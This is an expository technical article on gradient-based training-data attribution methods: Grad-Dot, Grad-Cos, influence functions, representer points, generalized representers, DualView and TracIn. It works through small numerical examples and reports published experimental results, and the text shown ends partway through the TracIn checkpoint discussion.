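# Gradient-similarity methods for training-data attribution, including TracIn and representer points

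## What it means to compare training and test gradients

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. Given a trained model and one of its predictions, an attribution method scores each training example by how much it mattered to that prediction. Practitioners use these scores to explain individual predictions, find mislabelled or maliciously planted examples, and decide which data to keep. The direct way to compute the scores is to retrain the model without each example in turn and measure what changes, but this takes far too much computation for all but small training sets.

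Gradient-similarity methods use relatively little computation to approximate a training example's influence on a model. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that a training example can affect a model trained by gradient descent only through the example's gradients, so the right gradients ought to reveal its influence. The methods differ in which gradients they compare and how.

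### One step on one example

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters and written θ. The loss L(z; θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z, which consists of an input and its target. The per-example gradient g(z) is the derivative of that loss with respect to θ. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, so a step on z with learning rate η changes θ to θ − η g(z).

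That step also changes the loss on every other example. For a second example z′, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(z′; θ − η g(z)) ≈ L(z′; θ) − η g(z)·g(z′),

where the dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, a step on z lowers the loss on z′ as well, by about the learning rate times the dot product. If it is negative, learning z makes the model worse at z′. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

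This prediction is easy to check on a real network by taking the update step and measuring the change in loss. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) did so in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, using a small classifier of handwritten digits (three hidden layers, 240,000 parameters). Across many update steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.978. TracIn, the method they introduced, adds up these products over the training run.

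The simplest attribution score takes the dot product once, at the final model:

Grad-Dot(z, z′) = g(z)·g(z′).

Grad-Cos first scales both gradients to length one:

Grad-Cos(z, z′) = g(z)·g(z′) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(z′)‖).

The names Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos come from *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020). Grad-Dot depends on both the length and direction of the gradients, so a training example with a very long gradient can score highly for almost any test example. Grad-Cos depends on direction alone and lies between −1 and 1.

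### Similarity from the network's side

A dot product of gradients predicts the effect of a training step, but it can also be read as a measure of how similar two inputs are. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) proposed this reading in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, which first appeared in 2019. They had trained a network to align satellite images with building maps. Although the maps in the training data were badly aligned, the network reduced the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. Their explanation was that the network averages out label noise over similar inputs. To test this, they needed to know which inputs the network treats as similar. Pixel distance does not measure that, and the activations of another network measure it only indirectly.

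Their answer starts from a small intervention. Suppose one wants to change the output f(x) on one input by a small amount ε. The shortest parameter step that does so lies along the gradient of the output, ∇f(x), and it changes the output on a second input x′ by ε times

∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If this ratio is close to one, an update that changes the output on x changes the output on x′ by a similar amount, so the network hardly distinguishes the two inputs. If it is near zero, the network can learn about x with little effect on its output for x′. Because the ratio is not symmetric in x and x′, Charpiat and colleagues also use the plain dot product and the cosine. They prove that for ordinary networks with a linear last layer, a cosine of one implies identical outputs.

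Charpiat and colleagues use gradients of the output, whereas Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos use gradients of the loss. For a model with a single output, the loss gradient is the output gradient times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for squared loss is the prediction error. Charpiat and colleagues deliberately left this factor out because, late in training on noisy labels, the remaining error is mostly noise, and whether the loss gradient points along the output gradient or against it is more or less random. The factor is still informative for attribution, because an example that the model already fits perfectly no longer changes the parameters, however similar it is to the test input.

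### Inside a single layer

Most of a network's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply a vector of input activations h by a weight matrix W. Let d be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, that is, the error signal that backpropagation delivers to the layer. Weight W_ij connects input j to output i, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is d_i h_j. The gradient for the whole matrix is then the outer product d hᵀ, and for two examples the dot product of the layer gradients factors:

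Σ_ij (d_i h_j)(d′_i h′_j) = (d·d′)(h·h′).

The factor h·h′ compares the layer's inputs on the two examples, and d·d′ compares the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Two training images that produce nearly the same input to the layer but have contradictory labels can have a large h·h′ and a negative d·d′, in which case a gradient step on one increases the loss on the other. The factored form also reduces computation. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million gradient entries per example, but the dot product requires only the two thousand numbers in d and h for each example.

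Charpiat and colleagues reach the same structure by writing the gradient as a list of activations, each multiplied by the sensitivity of the neuron that uses it. Their similarity is therefore a weighted comparison of activations, with weights that come from the network rather than from a researcher's choice of layer. This factoring fails when a layer applies the same weights at several positions, as a convolutional layer does across an image. The gradient is then a sum of outer products, one per position, and the dot product of two such sums has a term for every pair of positions.

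### Adding curvature: the influence function

Both scores so far are based on one step on one example and don't account for the rest of the training set. The influence function, an older idea from robust statistics, does account for it. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all the training examples cancel. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The cancellation fails by ε g(z), and the parameters have to move until the other examples' gradients have changed enough to restore it. How fast the average gradient changes as the parameters move is what the Hessian H describes, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The required move is −ε H⁻¹ g(z). Multiplying by the test gradient gives the change in test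 loss, and with the sign turned so that a positive score means a helpful example, the influence function is

g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Removing z from a training set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so this score divided by n estimates how much the removal would raise the test loss.

The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because the other training examples keep the model from moving far along them. It gives more weight to flat directions, where one example can move the model a long way. Koh and Liang show the effect of omitting it in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image with the test image's label then appears helpful and every image with the other label appears harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images share the test image's label.

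The influence function is a second-order method because it uses the Hessian H, whereas Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos are first-order methods, which use only gradients. The time needed to form and invert H directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid the explicit inverse, but they still have to rerun their approximation for each test example. The derivation also assumes a strictly convex loss and a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that deep networks generally violate both assumptions. Implementations usually add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal (damping) so that an inverse exists.

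*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) relates the three scores through the increase in test loss after a single step that unlearns some training data. Grad-Dot gives this increase for a plain gradient step, Grad-Cos for a step of normalized length, and the influence function for a step of Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian. The paper identifies the normalized step with the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, but the match is loose because both rescale each parameter separately rather than the vector as a whole.

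### Two examples and three rankings

The scores disagree in the following example, which is small enough to solve by hand. The model is linear with two weights, its loss is ½(w·x − y)², and the weights start at w = (0, 0). Training example A has input (1, 1) and training example B has input (4, −1). The test input is also (1, 1), and all three targets are −1.

The gradient of the loss is (w·x − y)x. At w = 0, the factor w·x − y equals 1 for every example, so each example's gradient is its input x. The Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over A and B, which is the matrix with rows (8.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1).

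| Score against the test example | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 2 | 3 | B |
| Grad-Cos | 1 | 0.51 | A |
| Hessian-weighted, g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) | 2 | 0 | A |

A is the sensible answer because it is the test example itself, so a model trained to convergence on A alone predicts the test target exactly. A model trained from zero on B alone predicts about −0.18 where the target is −1, for a loss of 0.34. Removing B from the training set therefore doesn't increase the test loss, while removing A increases it considerably.

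Grad-Dot correctly predicts the effect of the next step. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on B lowers the test loss by 0.030 and one step on A lowers it by 0.020, matching the dot products of 3 and 2. B scores higher because its gradient is almost three times as long as A's, which outweighs its poorer alignment with the test gradient. But if one model trains only on A and another only on B, the model trained on B has the lower test loss for six steps, and the model trained on A has the lower loss from the seventh step onward. Grad-Dot's scores are therefore misleading when they are read as predictions of the outcome of training.

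Grad-Cos correctly ranks A above B because it ignores gradient length, but it still gives B half of A's score. The Hessian-weighted score gives B a score of zero. The loss is quadratic, so one Newton step from w = 0 reaches the exact solution, w = (−0.4, −0.6), and moves the test prediction from 0 to −1. A's gradient accounts for all of that change, and the two components of B's contribution cancel.

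Strictly speaking, 2 and 0 are not influence-function values, because w = 0, where the average gradient is (2.5, 0), is not a stationary point. At the minimum, the model fits both examples perfectly, so every gradient and every influence is zero. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general formula with a correction term for models that have not converged. Applied to this problem without damping, the formula gives zero for both A and B, since slightly changing the weight on an example that the model can fit exactly does not change the solution. Removing A altogether does have an effect, as the loss of 0.34 shows.

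### What a score should predict

The example raises two questions, one about the next step and one about the end of training, and researchers have settled on several ways to pose them.

Leave-one-out retraining is the oldest attribution method. It trains one model on all the data and another without the example, then compares their test losses. Doing this for n examples takes n + 1 training runs, and because modern training is random, the effect of one example is easily lost in the variation between runs. The method also understates the influence of redundant data. Pruthi and colleagues observe that if the training set contains two copies of an example, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the pair matters.

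Further training suits the common case in which an outsider has the final model but no access to how it was trained. Wei and colleagues propose continuing training from the final parameters, once with the full data and once without the example, and averaging the difference in output over random orderings of the data. This measures how sensitive the final model is to the example, which may differ from what the example contributed during the original training.

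The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) computes it by retraining the model on random subsets of the training set and predicting each retrained model's output on a test example as the sum of the attribution scores of the subset's members. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over test examples. In the two-example problem, with subsets of one example and the drop in test loss as the output, Grad-Dot would score −1 and the other two +1.

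LDS has become a standard measure, but computing it requires many training runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, with several retrainings for each. Repeated retraining helps because randomness in training pulls the measured correlation towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates that for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the variance due to retraining noise is 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of subset. By the paper's formula for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, this shrinks a score based on five retrainings per subset by nearly a quarter, so a low LDS partly reflects noise in training. LDS also predicts the result for each subset by adding up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*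 (2026) points out that such scores do not retain all the joint effects of examples that matter only in combination, a limit that more retraining cannot remove.

Because all three targets require so much computation, many papers use proxy tasks instead. To test how well a method finds mislabelled data, researchers corrupt some of the labels, rank the training examples by self-influence (an example's score on its own loss) and count how many corrupted examples appear near the top. This assumes that the model can learn a wrong label only from the example that carries it. Park and colleagues warn that results on such tasks may depend too much on the details of the task to be compared across settings.

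The other common proxy is retrieval. The identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues requires the highest-scoring training example to belong to the class that the model predicted for the test input. They consider this a minimal requirement for a plausible explanation, arguing that users will stop trusting a system that explains the label "cat" by pointing to a similar picture of a dog. A method can pass the test by finding training examples that resemble the test input, whether or not those examples affected the prediction.

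## Representer points: a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples

The scores in the previous section estimate how a prediction responds to a training step or to a change in the training set. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) instead split a network's output into one term per training example and used these terms as attribution scores. They showed that, under certain training conditions, the terms sum exactly to the output. The method does not use a Hessian, and after a short preparation it takes a fraction of a second to explain a new prediction.

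### The theorem and its proof

The theorem treats the network as two parts. Everything before the last layer turns an input into a feature vector f, and the last layer multiplies f by a weight matrix W. The entries of Wf are the logits, one raw score per class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Suppose training minimizes the average loss over n examples plus a penalty λ‖W‖² on the last layer, called L2 regularization or weight decay, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting.

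Let d_i be the derivative of the loss on training example i with respect to its logits. The loss gradient for W is then the outer product d_i f_iᵀ, as for any linear layer, and the derivative of the penalty is 2λW. At a stationary point the two cancel:

(1/n) Σ_i d_i f_iᵀ + 2λW = 0.

Solving for W gives

W = Σ_i α_i f_iᵀ, with α_i = −d_i / (2λn).

The last layer is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Multiplying it by the features f_t of a test input gives the theorem:

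W f_t = Σ_i α_i (f_i·f_t).

The term α_i (f_i·f_t) is the representer value of training example i. It has one entry per class, and summing the entries for a class over all training examples gives that class's logit.

The name comes from kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. Classical representer theorems describe the minimum of a loss over a space of functions, but training a deep network rarely finds a global minimum. The proof above requires only that the derivative with respect to the last layer be zero and that the loss include an L2 penalty, whose derivative is proportional to W and so lets us solve for W. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* extends the idea to other penalties, such as those used in recommender systems, and again gives each training example an importance and a similarity to the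 test input.

### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its representer value is positive, which raises the class's logit, and inhibitory if the value is negative. With cross-entropy loss, the entry of α_i for class j is (y_ij − p_ij)/(2λn), where p_ij is the predicted probability and y_ij is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. An example's coefficient is therefore positive for its own class, negative for every other class, and largest when the model fits the label worst.

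In many image networks the last features are never negative, so f_i·f_t cannot be negative either. Every training image labeled "horse" is then excitatory for the horse logit, and every other image is inhibitory. Koh and Liang objected to the same pattern in their own score when they left out the Hessian. Because only images of the predicted class can have positive values, such a model, if trained on its labels, also passes the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues almost by construction.

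Yeh and colleagues consider the inhibitory examples the method's main advantage. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image classifier on photographs of animals. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for the antelope class. Each shows antelopes alongside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and has the other animal's label. They conclude that such labels taught the network to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear with larger objects, and they suggest cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image.

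### Shares are not effects

A problem with a single weight shows what the decomposition does and does not measure. The model predicts w·f from one feature f. Training example C has feature 1 and target 2, and training example D has feature 2 and target 1. The loss is half the squared error and λ = 0.25, so training minimizes

½[½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 1)²] + 0.25w².

Setting the derivative, 3w − 2, to zero gives w = 2/3 and a prediction of 2 at feature 3. Since 2λn = 1, each coefficient α is the target minus the prediction.

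| Training example | α | Share of the prediction | Change in the prediction due to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4/3 | +4 | +0.8 |
| D | −1/3 | −2 | −1 |

The last column comes from solving the problem again without one example's loss term. The other loss term keeps its factor of ½ so that the penalty remains equally strong relative to it. Without C, the weight is 0.4 and the prediction falls to 1.2. Without D, the weight is 1 and the prediction rises to 3.

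The shares add up to 2, as the theorem requires, but they are far from the effects of removal. C's share is larger in magnitude than D's, although removing D has the larger effect. This happens because removing one example changes the other's coefficient. When C is in the training set, the model predicts too high a value for D, so D pulls the weight down. Without C, the model predicts too low a value for D, and D's share changes from −2 to +1.2. Representer values divide up the trained model and don't describe the model that training on other data would have produced.

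The two-example problem from the previous section shows a similar gap. As λ shrinks towards zero, the prediction of −1 on the test input splits into −1.12 from A and +0.12 from B. B therefore appears to oppose the prediction, although training on B alone moves the prediction from 0 to −0.18, in the same direction as training on A. One practical advantage of representer values is that dividing by λ keeps them informative when the model fits the training data exactly, where Grad-Dot and the influence function are zero.

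### Explaining a network that is already trained

Most networks are not at a stationary point of a loss with this penalty. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep the network's features and refit the last layer, using the original network's outputs as targets instead of the labels. For a classifier, the refitting loss is the cross-entropy between the original probabilities and the new ones, plus the penalty λ‖W‖². The problem is convex in W, so a standard optimizer started from the original weights can solve it. A small λ keeps the new outputs close to the old ones but slows convergence.

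Refitting also changes what the coefficients mean. If q_ij is the original network's probability for class j on example i and p_ij is the refitted one, then α_ij = (q_ij − p_ij)/(2λn). The coefficient now measures how far the penalty has moved the refitted probability from the original. The label no longer appears in the formula, so a wrong label matters only to the extent that the original network learned it.

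*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) distinguishes post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, from intrinsic methods, which depend on a model designed to be interpretable. It lists representer points as post-hoc, which fits the refitted version. If developers train with the penalty from the start, as Yeh and colleagues also propose, the theorem describes the deployed model itself and the method is closer to an intrinsic one.

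### The 2018 experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested the refitting on a VGG-16 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with λ = 0.001. The refitting and decomposition together took less than a minute, and the reconstructed probabilities correlated almost perfectly with the actual ones on both training and test images. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Two models that are confident about the same classes will produce highly correlated probabilities even if their last layers differ.

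The debugging experiment in "Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" used logistic regression to separate automobiles from horses after flipping 40% of the training labels, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. A simulated user then checked training examples in the order each method proposed, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. Ordering the examples by |α_ij|, where j is the training label of example i, uncovered as many wrong labels as influence functions did and gave higher test accuracy after the corrections. Both methods did better than a random order.

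But for logistic regression, the size of that coefficient is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the given label, so sorting by it gives the same order as sorting by training loss. The experiment therefore shows that high-loss examples are worth checking when many labels are wrong, but it doesn't test the similarity factor f_i·f_t, which makes representer values specific to a test input.

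The speed advantage of representer points is much clearer. On CIFAR-10, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per test image, with large variation between images. Representer points took 7.1 seconds for a single refitting and then 0.10 seconds per test image. For 50 test images, influence functions would take about 3.7 hours and representer points about 12 seconds. On the animal photographs, influence functions averaged 173 seconds per image, while representer points took 12.4 seconds for the refitting and then 0.19 seconds per image.

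Yeh and colleagues also report that for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images they examined, the influence function was exactly zero for every training example. They attribute this to its use of the test loss, which is flat when the model is confident and correct. Representer values decompose the logit, which does not flatten. The difference comes mostly from the choice of output, since one can also compute an influence function for the logit.

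### How the penalty affects the explanation

The refitted coefficients depend on λ, which the user chooses. In the one-weight problem, reducing λ from 0.25 to 0.01 raises the prediction from 2 to about 2.4, while C's share goes from 4 to about 90 and D's from −2 to about −88. This happens because one weight cannot fit both targets, so the errors remain while the divisor shrinks with λ. In a model that can fit every target, the errors shrink along with λ and the shares approach fixed values, as they do for A and B.

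A small λ also makes the decomposition sensitive to incomplete training. If the optimizer stops where the gradient of the full objective is r instead of zero, the sum over training examples differs from the weight matrix by r/(2λ). At λ = 0.001, this error is 500 times the leftover gradient. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish training the last layer with a line search or with L-BFGS, an optimizer that converges more precisely than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

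Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, show that the top-ranked training images can depend on λ. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet classifier with four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1. For one CIFAR-10 test image, no two values gave the same top three training images, so it is unclear which list explains the original network.

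They also found the opposite problem, explanations that vary too little. With λ fixed, four test images of the same predicted class had the same three top training images in the same order. Test images within a class have similar features, so the factor f_i·f_t changes little from one to the next, and the training examples with the largest α_i f_i stay at the top. The explanation describes the class more than the individual image. This weakens the antelope finding, because the four training images that recur in all 12 errors may be the most inhibitory for antelopes in general, including those the network classifies correctly.

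### Local Jacobian expansion

Sui and colleagues respond to both problems with a decomposition of the original last layer that needs no L2 penalty. They assume that the trained weights W are close to a stationary point of the ordinary loss, and they take one small step of gradient ascent to a nearby point W*. Let g_i be the loss gradient of example i at W*, and let H be the Hessian of the average loss there, both for the last layer only. A first-order expansion of the average gradient around W* gives

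0 ≈ (1/n) Σ_i g_i + H(W − W*),

and solving for W gives

W ≈ Σ_i (1/n)(W* − H⁻¹ g_i).

Multiplying by the test features f_t again yields one share per training example. The paper then rewrites each share as a coefficient times f_i·f_t, but this involves dividing by a feature vector, so the form above is easier to interpret.

The first part of each share, W* f_t / n, is the same for all training examples, so the ranking depends only on the second part. That part is the example's last-layer influence on the logit, computed at W* instead of W. Sui and colleagues describe the differences from influence functions as subtle. Their method therefore avoids the refitting problem by bringing back the inverse Hessian, though only for one layer.

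The constant part can also hide the direction of an example's effect. Without a penalty, the one-weight problem has w = 0.8 and a prediction of 2.4 at feature 3. As W* approaches W, the shares approach 1.2 + 0.72 = 1.92 for C and 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48 for D. D looks mildly excitatory because its share is positive, but removing it would raise the prediction to 6.

On CIFAR-10, the expansion gave test images of the same class different top examples, as Sui and colleagues wanted, and for one test image the top three stayed the same when the ascent step's learning rate varied from 0.0005 to 0.01. They also repeated the debugging test with 20–30% of the labels flipped. In the image task, after the simulated user had checked 40% of the data, the expansion had found about 60 more wrong labels than the original representer points, an improvement of 3%. In a sentiment task on film reviews, the improvement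 was about 1%, or 35 labels. Any score that singles out high-loss examples does well at label debugging, so these small gains are weak evidence that the individual explanations are more accurate.

The expansion still requires a model trained nearly to convergence. Sui and colleagues note that early stopping, which aims to prevent overfitting by ending training before the loss levels off, breaks this assumption.

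### Beyond the last layer: generalized representers

The theorem treats the features as fixed. If training on an example helped the network's earlier layers learn to detect stripes, the example's representer value doesn't reflect that. Yeh and colleagues point out that one can apply the theorem at a hidden layer by treating the network up to that layer as a separate model, but the resulting values still don't reflect how examples affected the layers below it.

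Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, keep the structure of the sum and replace its two ingredients. In their general form, the score of training example x_i for a test input x is

α_i K(x_i, x),

where α_i is the example's global importance, the same for every test input, and the kernel K measures the similarity of the two inputs. The original method uses the dot product of last-layer features as K. Using the tangent kernel instead, the dot product of the gradients of the model's output on the two inputs, brings in every layer. The influence function also has this form, with a kernel that places the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. TracIn uses a different tangent kernel at each checkpoint, so it is a sum of such scores.

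Tsai and colleagues justify the product form with a set of axioms. One requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other. Another requires that if one training example has no effect on a second, the second have none on the first, provided that both affect themselves. A third requires the product of the effects around a cycle of training examples to be the same in both directions. Together with two technical conditions, these axioms lead to the product form. A separate efficiency axiom requires the scores to add up to the prediction. They can do so exactly only if the model is a weighted sum of kernel values at the training examples. Otherwise, one can fit the closest such sum, as Yeh and colleagues do when they refit the last layer.

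The axioms are less decisive than they may seem. One of the technical conditions, taken literally, requires that no example have a negative effect on its own output. In a binary classifier with a single logit, negative-class examples violate this condition because they push their own logit down. The axioms also don't require a score to match the effect of removing the example. For example, the shares of +4 and −2 in the one-weight problem satisfy the efficiency axiom.

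The practical question is how to choose α_i. Tsai and colleagues compare three options. They can refit a kernel model to the network's outputs and use the loss derivatives of the refitted model, as representer points do. They can skip the refitting and use the derivatives of the original network's loss at the end of training. Or they can track the network during training and set

α_i = −Σ_t (η_t / |B_t|) ∂L_i/∂f(x_i),

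where the sum runs over the steps t whose batch B_t contained the example, and η_t is the learning rate. This tracked importance records how hard an example pushed on its own output over the whole run, including the early steps before the model had fitted it.

To test the choices, they deleted up to 10% of the training data separately for each test input, starting with the examples a method scored most negative, and measured how much the prediction score rose. The table gives the average rise over several deletion sizes, so higher is better. All four tasks are binary and use small convolutional networks, with about 6,000 training examples per class. Toxicity contains online comments, and AG News contains news articles.

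| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points (last layer, refitted importance) | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last layer, tracked importance | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tangent kernel of the final model, tracked importance | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence function | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Random deletion | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

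The first two rows use the same last-layer similarity and differ only in the importance. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, changing the importance improves the results more than the later switch to the tangent kernel does. The original method's weakness in these tests therefore comes at least as much from its coefficients as from its restriction to one layer. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the coefficients do poorly because the loss is flat near convergence, so its derivatives carry little information about which examples mattered earlier. The influence function's low scores on text are not a fair measure of that method, because the comparison used only last-layer parameters there to save computation.

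Tracking requires a record of the loss derivatives from the training run, but not the saved checkpoints that TracIn uses. Someone who has only the finished model must use the final derivatives instead. With the tangent kernel, these scored 2.41 on MNIST and 2.81 on CIFAR-10, lower than the tracked version but higher than the refitted one, which scored 1.88 and 2.27.

### A support-vector surrogate

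With cross-entropy loss, no example's derivative is ever exactly zero, so every training example has some weight in every prediction. Explanations are therefore hard to read when the dataset has millions of examples. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) produces shorter explanations by replacing the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. It justifies this replacement with theoretical results showing that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on cross-entropy also converges towards a maximum-margin solution.

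Fitting the support vector machine produces a non-negative number λ_ij for each training example i and class j. (These numbers, the dual variables, have nothing to do with the penalty λ above.) The score of example i for class c is

- (Σ_{j≠c} λ_ij)(f_i·f_t) if the example belongs to class c,
- −λ_ic (f_i·f_t) if it belongs to another class.

This is the representer decomposition with a different loss. When the feature similarity is positive, examples of class c are again excitatory and other examples are inhibitory. But an example safely outside the margin has dual variables of zero, so it does not appear in the explanation. If the features stay fixed, deleting such an example would leave the support vector machine unchanged, so its score of zero also correctly gives the effect of removing it. Another setting controls how many examples may fall inside the margin, and thus how many appear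 in an explanation.

Yolcu and colleagues report results comparable to those of competing methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with much less computation. One of their tests adds a fixed visual mark to some training images of a single class, so that the network learns to associate the mark with that class. They then add the mark to test images of other classes and select those the network misclassifies as the marked class. A method passes if the training example it ranks highest has the mark. This is closer to a causal test than matching class labels, since the experimenters know what caused the error, but it covers only one simple kind of shortcut.

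In *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor to DualView that combines this scoring method with an account of which input features connect a training example to the test input. They report that it produces explanations up to 4,100,000 times faster than the original influence functions and up to 11,000 times faster than the most efficient approximation available. Yeh and colleagues had already taken a step towards such feature-level explanations by differentiating the representer sum with respect to the test image, which splits the usual map of influential pixels into one map per training example. For a test image of a zebra, they found that the map for a training image with a clearly visible face focused on the face, while the maps for less clear images put more weight on the background.

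## TracIn: adding up gradient products along the training run

TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence", measures a training example's influence by adding up how much each training step on that example changes the loss on a test example. Influence functions and representer points instead use the finished model and require it to be near a stationary point. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that earlier methods define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters during training.

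### The idealized score

Pruthi and colleagues begin with a definition that is too impractical to use directly. Suppose each training step uses a single example, and let θ_t be the parameters before step t. The idealized influence of a training example z on a test example z′ is the total drop in test loss over the steps that used z:

TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ_{t: z_t = z} [L(z′; θ_t) − L(z′; θ_{t+1})].

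A training example with a positive score is a proponent of the test example, and one with a negative score is an opponent. Koh and Liang used "helpful" and "harmful", but those words are confusing when the test example is mislabeled, because a proponent then helps the model learn a mistake.

By the completeness lemma, the scores summed over all training examples equal L(z′; θ_0) − L(z′; θ_T), the total drop in test loss over training. Each step uses exactly one example, and the loss after one step is the loss before the next, so the intermediate losses cancel. The lemma doesn't assume convergence, convexity or a small learning rate, but it also doesn't show that the credit goes to the right example, since any rule that assigns each step's loss change to some training example would give the same total.

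Computing the idealized score requires measuring the test loss before and after every training step, so one has to choose the test example before training starts. But people usually want to explain a prediction after they have seen it.

### From loss changes to gradient products

The next step replaces each loss change with the first-order approximation from the first section, the learning rate η_t times the dot product of the two gradients. Writing g_t(z) for the gradient at θ_t, this gives the score that Pruthi and colleagues call TracIn:

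TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_{t: z_t = z} η_t g_t(z)·g_t(z′).

The scores now add up only approximately to the total loss reduction. The correlation of 0.978 on MNIST, described earlier, is for the loss change at each step. It doesn't show that the sum over steps predicts what would happen if the model were trained without the example.

Training on one example at a time would be far too slow for most networks, so practical training uses minibatches. The idealized score doesn't extend to them, because the loss changes once for the whole batch and, as Pruthi and colleagues note, there is no obvious way to divide that change among its members. The first-order approximation solves this problem because it is linear in the update. The update is the average of b gradients, so the predicted loss change is a sum of b terms, one per example:

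TracIn(z, z′) = (1/b) Σ_{t: z ∈ B_t} η_t g_t(z)·g_t(z′),

where B_t is the batch at step t.

### The checkpoint form

This version still requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples each batch contained. Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose TracInCP, which uses k checkpoints that developers often save anyway:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ_{i=1..k} η_i g(z; θ_i)·g(z′; θ_i).

Here θ_i are the parameters at checkpoint i and η_i is the learning rate between checkpoints i−1 and i. The derivation assumes that between checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It also approximates an example's gradient at the time of the visit by its gradient at the next checkpoint. If the checkpoints are many epochs apart, these assumptions fail and the scores no longer add up to the loss reduction, although Pruthi and colleagues still consider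 them a useful measure of influence.

The formula can also be read as approximating how a training step on z at each saved checkpoint would have changed the test loss. Under this reading, one can also score an example that was never in the training set, although it had no part in producing the checkpoints.

### Two steps worked through

The regression problem from the first section shows what each approximation does. The weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and training takes one step on A and then one on B. The test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.320 after the step on A, and to 0.174 after the step on B.

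| Score against the test example | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss reduction (TracInIdeal) | 0.180 | 0.146 | 0.326 |
| First-order score at each step (TracIn) | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.368 |
| One checkpoint before both steps | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| One checkpoint after both steps | 0.070 | −0.087 | −0.017 |

The first-order scores are each about 0.02 too high because the test loss flattens during the step. Their order is correct, but their sum exceeds the true reduction by 13%. The relative error would shrink in proportion to the learning rate.

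A checkpoint at the start reverses the ranking. At w = 0 the model has the same error on every example, so B scores higher than A because its gradient is longer, as it did under Grad-Dot. In the actual run, the first step is on A and reduces the error on the test example from 1 to 0.8 and the error on B from 1 to 0.7. Both errors scale the gradient product, so B's score falls from 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168.

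The checkpoint at the end, which the derivation calls for, creates a different problem. A learning rate of 0.1 is large for B, so its step moves the model's prediction for B from −0.3 to −1.49, past the target of −1. B's gradient therefore has the opposite sign at the final weights, and B appears to be an opponent even though its step lowered the test loss.

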